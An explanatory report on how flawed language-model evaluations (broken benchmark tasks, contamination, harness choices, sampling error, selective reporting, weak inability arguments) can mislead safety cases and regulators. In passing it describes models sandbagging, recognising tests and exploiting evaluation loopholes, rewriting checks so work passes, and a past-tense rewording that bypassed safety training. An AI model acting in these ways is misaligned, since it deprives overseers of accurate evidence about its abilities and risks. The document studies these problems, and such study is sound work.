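# How unreliable language-model evaluations could mislead AI safety assessments and regulatory decisions

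## What are language-model evaluations, and which decisions rest on them?

A language model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. A language-model evaluation, or test, gives a model tasks or situations and scores what it does. Developers use evaluations to check whether a new model improves on the last, and businesses use them to check whether a model can do the work they need. The stakes are higher when companies and governments use them to find out whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a network, whether it treats some groups of people worse than others, and whether it lies or oversteps its instructions.

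The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, observes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already conceded in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many existing sets of tests were poor indicators of what a model can do or how safe it is.

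### The main kinds of test

The simplest kind of evaluation is the question benchmark, a fixed, reusable set of test items with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent one, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, the centre at the US standards institute NIST that tests AI models. It has 600 chemistry questions on "dual-use" matters, where the same process could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got half the questions right. The best got about 67%. The company kept the questions private so that they would not appear in any model's training data.

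Other evaluators test agents, which are models with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that work through a task in many steps. The evaluator sets a goal and scores what the agent achieves. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a body of real software. Such a result depends on the set-up as well as the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the tools, the settings and the amount of computing among the background conditions of a test. The same model may do much better with more tools or more computing. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability.

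In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. A chemist might ask a model for a dangerous recipe and, if it refuses, split the request into small steps that each look harmless. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red-teamers can adapt to the model they are testing. But the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or money, so a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

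A human uplift trial measures people. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the other resources they have. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, while in fact it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. Nobody could have learned that from a test of the model alone. Such trials are scarce, though. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes evaluations with representative numbers of human participants as uncommon beyond basic red-teaming. The method is still unsettled too: with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the institute opened a first draft of guidance to public comment until February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

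Benchmarks, agent tasks and uplift trials usually serve as capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when evaluators make it try. Propensity evaluations test what a model tends to do when it has the choice. For example, an evaluator might give an agent a programming job with automatic checks that no honest solution can pass, leave the file with the checks open to editing, and watch whether the agent reports failure or rewrites the checks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* names lying and doing unassigned things as behaviours that evaluators typically look for. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that proof that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. A model that behaves well throughout a test may also still be able to do harm.

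### Reliability and construct validity

A test's reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when repeated under equivalent conditions. A bathroom scale that reads 68 kilograms, then 73, then 65 for the same person within a minute is unreliable. A scale that reads 65 every time for a person who weighs 70 is reliable but inaccurate. Accuracy of this kind is part of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures.

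Averaging twenty weighings will largely correct the first scale's error but not the second's. Language models have the first scale's problem, because they usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on another day. Carro and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to use significance tests and confidence intervals, which help separate real differences from chance.

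Construct validity is harder to secure. Language-model evaluations usually fall short on it because they measure something other than what evaluators want to know, like using an accurate scale to judge somebody's health. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that her team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model, but DualChem scores models on their answers to questions, and no novice has to make anything. A score of 67% could therefore go with a great deal of uplift or with hardly any. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for researchers who study how AI affects its users, first requires evaluators to state precisely what they are measuring, what counts as a pass and why it matters.

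A constant error can also be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A scale that always reads five kilograms low is good enough for following a diet, because it still measures changes correctly, but it can't safely be used to enforce a lift's weight limit. Safety rules mostly need tests that are accurate in absolute terms, because they depend on a model's actual level rather than on whether it beats its predecessor.

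The harm a misleading test result can do depends on the direction of the error. False reassurance, where a dangerous model looks safe, may put a dangerous tool into many hands. A false alarm, where a harmless model looks dangerous, may keep a useful tool from people who need it or commit a developer to safeguards that protect nobody. The same flaw can have different effects in different tests. If a model has memorised the answers to a benchmark, its score will be too high, which makes the model look better than it is in a mathematics test but may raise a false alarm in a test of hacking skill. Deliberate underperformance by a model, known as sandbagging, lowers the score and so can hide a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments.

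Evaluators can unknowingly penalize one kind of error less than another. If they count only harmful answers as failures, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score. Anthropic asks wellbeing researchers to count needless refusals as failures too.

### Where results enter decisions

Evaluations affect decisions most directly through developers' own policies. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents with such commitments in 2025. In the version of OpenAI's policy that they summarise, the company must have security controls and safeguards for a model at the "High" level, and must halt further development at the "Critical" level until specified protections are in place. A policy can take effect even if tests don't show that a model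 has crossed a threshold. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule it out.

Outsiders learn the results mainly from the system card, a report that the developer publishes with a model and that includes its safety tests. NPR found that developers sometimes give little detail about how they reached those results.

Evaluation results can serve as evidence in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. The paper sketches an example in which a developer argues that its model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer's reason is that the model is not capable enough to cause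 such an event, and it offers test results as evidence.

Governments also test models themselves. CAISSI does this in the United States, though Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some laws also place duties on developers. Carro and colleagues call the European Union the first mover in government-mandated evaluation of general-purpose models, through its AI Act, and Bengio and colleagues write that California's SB 53 requires developers to share information about risks in some cases.

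Buyers also rely on tests. Buhl and colleagues list procurement among the decisions that a safety case can inform, and when a public body writes a minimum benchmark score into a tender, every bidder has to meet it.

### From test item to decision

All these routes lead from test items to a score, then to a claim about the model, a claim about risk, and finally a decision. DualChem can illustrate these steps, with an imagined regulator making the decision.

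| Link | Example | What has to be true for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 600 dual-use chemistry questions | The marking is correct and a repeat would give much the same result |
| Score | 67% correct | The questions represent the skill, and the model did its best |
| Claim about the model | It is competent in dual-use chemistry | Knowledge is what a novice lacks, and the model on sale would supply it |
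| Claim about risk | More novices could make a dangerous substance | The added risk is greater than society should accept |
| Decision | The developer must restrict chemistry answers | |

Each step needs something that the previous step does not supply, and even the first takes more judgment than it seems to. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators may confuse the criterion (what makes an answer good) with the metric (the number used to represent it), and then be unable to ask whether the metric fits the criterion.

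The evidence is weakest for the step from model to risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives several reasons. Real-world tasks often have vague goals, outcomes that are hard to measure, and settings that are hard to reproduce in tests, and most assessments examine a model in isolation from the people and other systems it will work with. The released product may also differ from what was tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises the case of a safeguard that nobody has tested with the permissions and components used after release. In the chemistry example, the risk also depends on laboratory skills and materials, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much material barriers still hold back would-be weapon makers.

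The last step requires a judgement about how much risk is too much, which test scores alone can't provide. Developers currently make that judgement themselves before a release, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating their choices.

Associated Press contrasts AI evaluation with car safety testing. Government engineers crash a car with a dummy inside into a wall, publish the data and set standards. The dummy stands in for a human body and the wall for a collision, so the score is closely tied to the harm it is meant to predict. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) argues more generally that testing has made other industries safer where it tracked real-world risks, and that records of actual failures helped to correct the tests. For instance, reports of medical devices that failed patients of some races informed new US guidelines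 on whom makers should include in trials. Such records are sparse for AI. Bengio and colleagues cite the lack of incident reporting and monitoring as one reason nobody can say how well current risk management works.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues' report comes closest to an official statement of the problem. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be once people use it. The report has standing because governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. However, it is a research review by independent writers who had full discretion over the text, and it does not commit any government to its view of the problem.

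They trace the gap to three limitations. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to. On a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may use a shortcut to pick the right option, which inflates its score.

Benchmark results also predict a model's behaviour in use poorly, even when the benchmark itself is sound. In one study, training models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. In another, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

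Testers also cannot foresee every way a model will fail. For example, researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

Unreliable evaluations can overstate or understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues say that tests often make models look more useful than they prove to be at work. In one study, an agent wrote code that ran, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. When they discuss danger, they worry more about what tests miss. They judge that reliable testing before release became harder during 2025, as models more often distinguished test settings from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

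## How can a test score be wrong?

A test score can be too high, too low or off by chance. On a test of a dangerous skill, a score that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. Some of the best-documented errors are in coding benchmarks, because much of their material is public and outsiders can check it.

### Broken questions and faulty marking

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. It uses problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The changed code must then pass all the automatic checks from the original fix, which the model never sees.

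The programmers wrote many of those checks to confirm their own repair, so a different correct repair may fail and lower the model's score. In one task, the bug report was about a setting that had no effect. To pass the check, a repair had to produce a warning with particular wording, which the programmers had chosen in a discussion that the model could not read.

Faults in the coding benchmark SWE-bench mattered for safety because OpenAI used it to assess dangerous capabilities. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) lists it among several evaluations that tracked the "Medium" level of "Model Autonomy" in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on such capabilities. OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of three reviewers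 found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3% of them, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the old one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the old benchmark had understated what the model could do.

This error was dangerous because a model could have reached the Preparedness Framework's Medium level of autonomy while its score indicated a lower level. However, OpenAI does not name any risk rating that depended on the faulty score, and its other evaluations might have caught the mistake.

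The repaired benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, lasted about 18 months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the checks required details that the description did not give, such as a function name. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features that the description did not mention. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the checks also tested whether two others were fixed.

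OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task was sound, about 82 of the 500 were faulty. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so faulty tasks could have caused most of their remaining failures.

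OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also added it to its public dashboard, partly to ground "AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, saying that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

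In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final judgement, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%, but OpenAI also counted tasks with checks too weak to catch an incomplete repair.

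Weak checks raise the score. They were the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents' review found them in 4.1%. The top pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers' count left only 482 sound ones, so the top score must have included at least 105 broken tasks. Weak checks can explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

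### Test material in the training data

A model may score too high on a benchmark because it memorised the answers from its training data, much of which comes from the web. Researchers call this contamination. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and describes contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith. More than a third of the benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing material, which may have been online for years.

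OpenAI tested three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for contamination in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get details of the task from each model. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and OpenAI checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini, given only a task's ID, supplied details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

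Contamination can help a model pass a test even when the question leaves out something the checks require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a parameter called "edit_only", which was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it. A model that remembers the original fix can therefore pass checks that a better programmer who has never seen the fix would fail.

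OpenAI showed that the models had seen some tasks, but not how much this had raised their scores. Evaluators can estimate this gain by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. Bean and colleagues cite such a comparison for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Scores dropped significantly on the new questions, which suggests that contamination had inflated the original scores. The method depends on the new questions being as hard as the original ones.

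A benchmark can also lose its value without its answers leaking, because developers can tailor their models to it using only the scores. If they keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, their models will gradually improve more on that benchmark than at the skill it is meant to measure.

### The software around the model

In most agent tests, a language model needs other software, known as a harness or scaffold, to pass it the task, store what has happened so far and carry out its actions. The choice of harness can greatly change the result. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness.

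A more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize made up of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. Its scores reflect how many actions a model needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 13.3% on the public games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts.

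OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, as it does in its own products. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The company had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later measured a large gap itself.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's newer model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all developers and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long records. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

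| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both are at "max" and 45 points when both are at "high". The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter at "none" than in the Standard harness at "max".

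OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. Many reports wrongly compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made the same mistake. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

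Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is more relevant to most safety decisions, because a model's danger depends on what people can get it to do with good tools. A capable model may score low in a bare harness because the test didn't bring out its full abilities.

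### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that evaluators could have asked. With another set, equally good and equally hard, the same model would probably get a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large such chance differences tend to be. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are independent of one another, it is approximately

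SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 10 points either way. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true level from about 40% to 60%. If a rule required safeguards at 55%, this test could not show whether the model needed them.

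Evaluators need four times as many questions to halve the margin of error. The best score on DualChem, the benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, is 67%, with a margin of just under 4 points. Comparisons between models are less certain than single scores because chance affects both scores. If two models each take a different set of 100 questions and get half right, the margin on the difference between their scores is about 14 points. The margin is usually smaller if both models answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to be hard for both and evaluators can compare the answers one by one.

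Related questions make the standard error larger. Suppose that the 100 questions consist of ten passages with ten questions on each. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all ten of its questions wrong. If the answers on each passage were always all right or all wrong, the test would in effect have only ten questions, and the margin would grow from 10 points to 31. In less extreme cases, evaluators can multiply the standard error by

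√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ measures how closely the results within a group go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten questions per group and ρ at 0.5, the margin is about 23 points. SWE-bench Verified is open to this problem, because its 500 tasks come from at most 12 projects. A model that happens to know one project well may gain on dozens of tasks at once.

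Repeating the test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't correct for an unlucky choice of questions.

The formula is also unreliable when a model never fails, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Suppose evaluators try 100 times to get a dangerous answer and never succeed. If the model gave one in 3% of independent attempts, evaluators would still see none in 100 attempts about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). The result is therefore compatible with about 30 dangerous answers in every 1,000 similar attempts, which could add up to many for a popular product.

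Sampling error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and it is the easiest error to estimate. Yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. This omission matters more when scores are close, because a model may then rank first by chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were so close that the benchmark could hardly separate them.

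### Weak construct validity

Even with enough sound questions and no contamination, a test may measure something other than what its makers claim. Bean and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on how common this is. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its makers concluded.

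Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no single agreed meaning, so two developers could both call their models harmless after testing for different things. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, so readers have to take the validity of the rest on trust.

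Poor construct validity can make a score too high or too low. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose convenient numbers, so a high score may overstate how well a model handles larger ones. 21.1% of the benchmarks also required answers in a particular structured format. A model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong loses the mark, so its score understates what it knows.

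Some of the review's percentages depend on who read the papers. When two experts assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, including many of the tests behind release decisions, so its figures can't show whether company safety tests are better or worse than academic ones. Bean and colleagues also drew up a checklist for makers of future benchmarks.

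### Selective reporting

Developers can mislead people with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. The scores work much like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead on the usual scale corresponds to winning about 64% of contests.

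In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 to find out who was testing unreleased models. They found that Meta had entered 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had entered 10. A developer could release the version with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished.

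This inflates scores even if the versions are equally good. Each measured score combines a model's real strength with some luck, and the highest of several scores has probably had good luck. In mathematical terms, if ŝ₁ to ŝₙ are the measured scores of n such versions, the expected value of the highest is greater than the expected value of any single one:

E[max(ŝ₁, …, ŝₙ)] > E[ŝₖ], for n ≥ 2

If 27 identical models each received a score with a 95% margin of error of 20 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

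Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports its result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the two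 scores for the identical model had overlapping margins of error, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from this kind of noise.

The two sides also disagree about whether the private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had capacity for. The paper discloses that several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

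The operators are right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but developers still gain an advantage by picking the version that voters like best. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but that assumes that voters' taste is a good guide to quality. After the release of Llama 4, the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised a version it had entered to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly available version to the site.

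Access to Arena data may give large developers a further advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and has a language model judge the answers, with no human votes. The experiment shows that Arena data helps on similar prompts, but it did not measure how much a model's position on the leaderboard would improve.

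Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's rules as of April 2026, still allows developers to test several versions of a model in private. If Arena tested a model before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It still shares the results of private tests only with the developer. Willison objected to this practice in 2025 because it hides how well a company's other attempts did.

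A test score can mislead readers if a developer runs the test several times and publishes only the best result. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of passing a safety test on any given run. If its developer runs the test five times, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least once, and readers of a system card that mentions only the pass would not know about the failures. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would instead have an incentive to publish the lowest score.

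## How does a wrong score pass into a safety case?

A wrong test score becomes dangerous when a developer or regulator draws a conclusion from it. In a safety case, the conclusion is often that a model can't do something harmful. The usual argument is that the model failed the test, so it lacks the ability, so it cannot cause the harm. An error in the score carries through to the conclusion, and each of the two inferences can add another error.

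### The inability argument

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers arrive at this argument. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer delays its release or pauses training until the developer has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer assumes it is unlikely to be dangerous.

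Evaluators can infer from a failed test that a model lacks an ability only if they have made an adequate effort to elicit it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a kind of programming error that lets an attacker overwrite a program's memory. Project Naptime then ran the same model with a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. A safety case based on the 5% score would have wrongly described the model as incapable of exploiting these errors.

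The same step also requires valid proxy tasks, meaning that a model that fails them could not do the real task either. Suppose evaluators ask a model to write an attack program from scratch. Its failure would be weak evidence of safety if a criminal only needed help adapting an existing program.

Evaluators can infer from a model's missing abilities that it will not cause harm only if they have a complete list of threats. A model that lacks every ability they listed may still cause harm in a way that nobody thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for instance, that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss.

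Doubts about these three assumptions add up. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 73%.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could in principle justify the assumptions for misuse risks. Evaluators then need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, rather than everything it can do. They can also have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose much of this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or someone steals them. If the danger is a model that acts on its own, evaluators would have to find the true limit of its abilities, and the two researchers know of no way to show that evaluators have found it.

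Some safety arguments also cover models that don't exist yet. Developers test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and assume that if a model lacks them, the dangerous abilities won't appear before the next round of tests. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict how much warning the precursors will give, or whether they will give any, since both kinds of ability could appear together.

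Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the experts found the justification inadequate. The second condition is very strict because, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions. A regulator who fully enforced it would stop the development of harmless models along with dangerous ones. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the power to stop development, because outsiders could then see which of them a safety case depends on most.

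### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. The developer believes the test catches 95% of dangerous models, but because of poor elicitation it catches only 60%. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Test catches 95% | Test catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
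| Dangerous models that pass | 5 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Harmless models that pass | 810 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Chance that a flagged model is harmless | 49% | 60% |

The developer thinks a pass has lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 0.6%. The correct figure is 4.7%, nearly eight times as high. The developer cannot detect the mistake from the result, which is a pass either way. Whether 4.7% is low enough for a release depends on the harm at stake.

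In general, if p is the chance of danger before the test, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches and f the share of harmless models that it flags, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The safety case depends on 1 − s, the share of dangerous models that the test misses. When s falls from 95% to 60%, that share rises from 5% to 40%, which is eight times as many misses. A further fall of the same size, from 60% to 25%, would raise it from 40% to 75%, which is less than double. Overestimating s by a given amount therefore distorts a safety case most when the test is supposed to be excellent.

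The table also shows how common false alarms can be. Even when the test catches 95% of dangerous models, about half of the models it flags are harmless, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones.

To estimate s, evaluators need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. Even a reported figure would overstate s for the new model if that model recognised the test and held back while the control did not.

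### What a clean result can show

Many safety tests end without a single harmful answer. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that such a result leaves open. If a model fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No failures in 300 trials therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out any lower rate.

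Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses them all could still give harmful answers to 0.57% of such requests, or about one in 174. A perfect score is therefore better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. A model that fails on one request in 100 would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure, compared with 59% for a model that fails on one in 1,000.

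The same difference appears in the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result. Suppose again that this chance is 10% before testing, and that a dangerous model fails twice as often as an acceptable one. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the chance to 0.8%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers the chance only to 7.9%. Kaur argues on such grounds that dismissing safety benchmarks altogether goes too far, since they are adequate for common harms. They are far too small for rare ones. Evaluators would need 2,995 prompts to ensure that a model that fails once in 1,000 requests passes with a clean result no more than 5% of the time, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined had 2,100.

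These figures also depend on the prompts being independent, but many benchmarks contain variants of the same request. With 25 variants of each request and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The highest failure rate consistent with a result of no failures then rises to roughly 2%.

Published reports often lack the numbers readers need for such a calculation. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. The missing figure is the one that matters to users, because they receive individual responses. In a preliminary look at nine such documents, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of failures and an exact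 number of trials.

The rule of three applies only to use that resembles the trials. In principle, a model could respond harmlessly to every kind of request in a benchmark but harmfully to most requests it receives after release. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

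A skilled red team can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team's campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the chance that the tested model is dangerous drops from 10% to 1.2%. But if the campaign would succeed against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure lowers that chance only to 6.9%. A high success rate against dangerous models therefore does not show that a test is good. Kaur also warns that a campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the team bases each prompt on the answer to the previous one.

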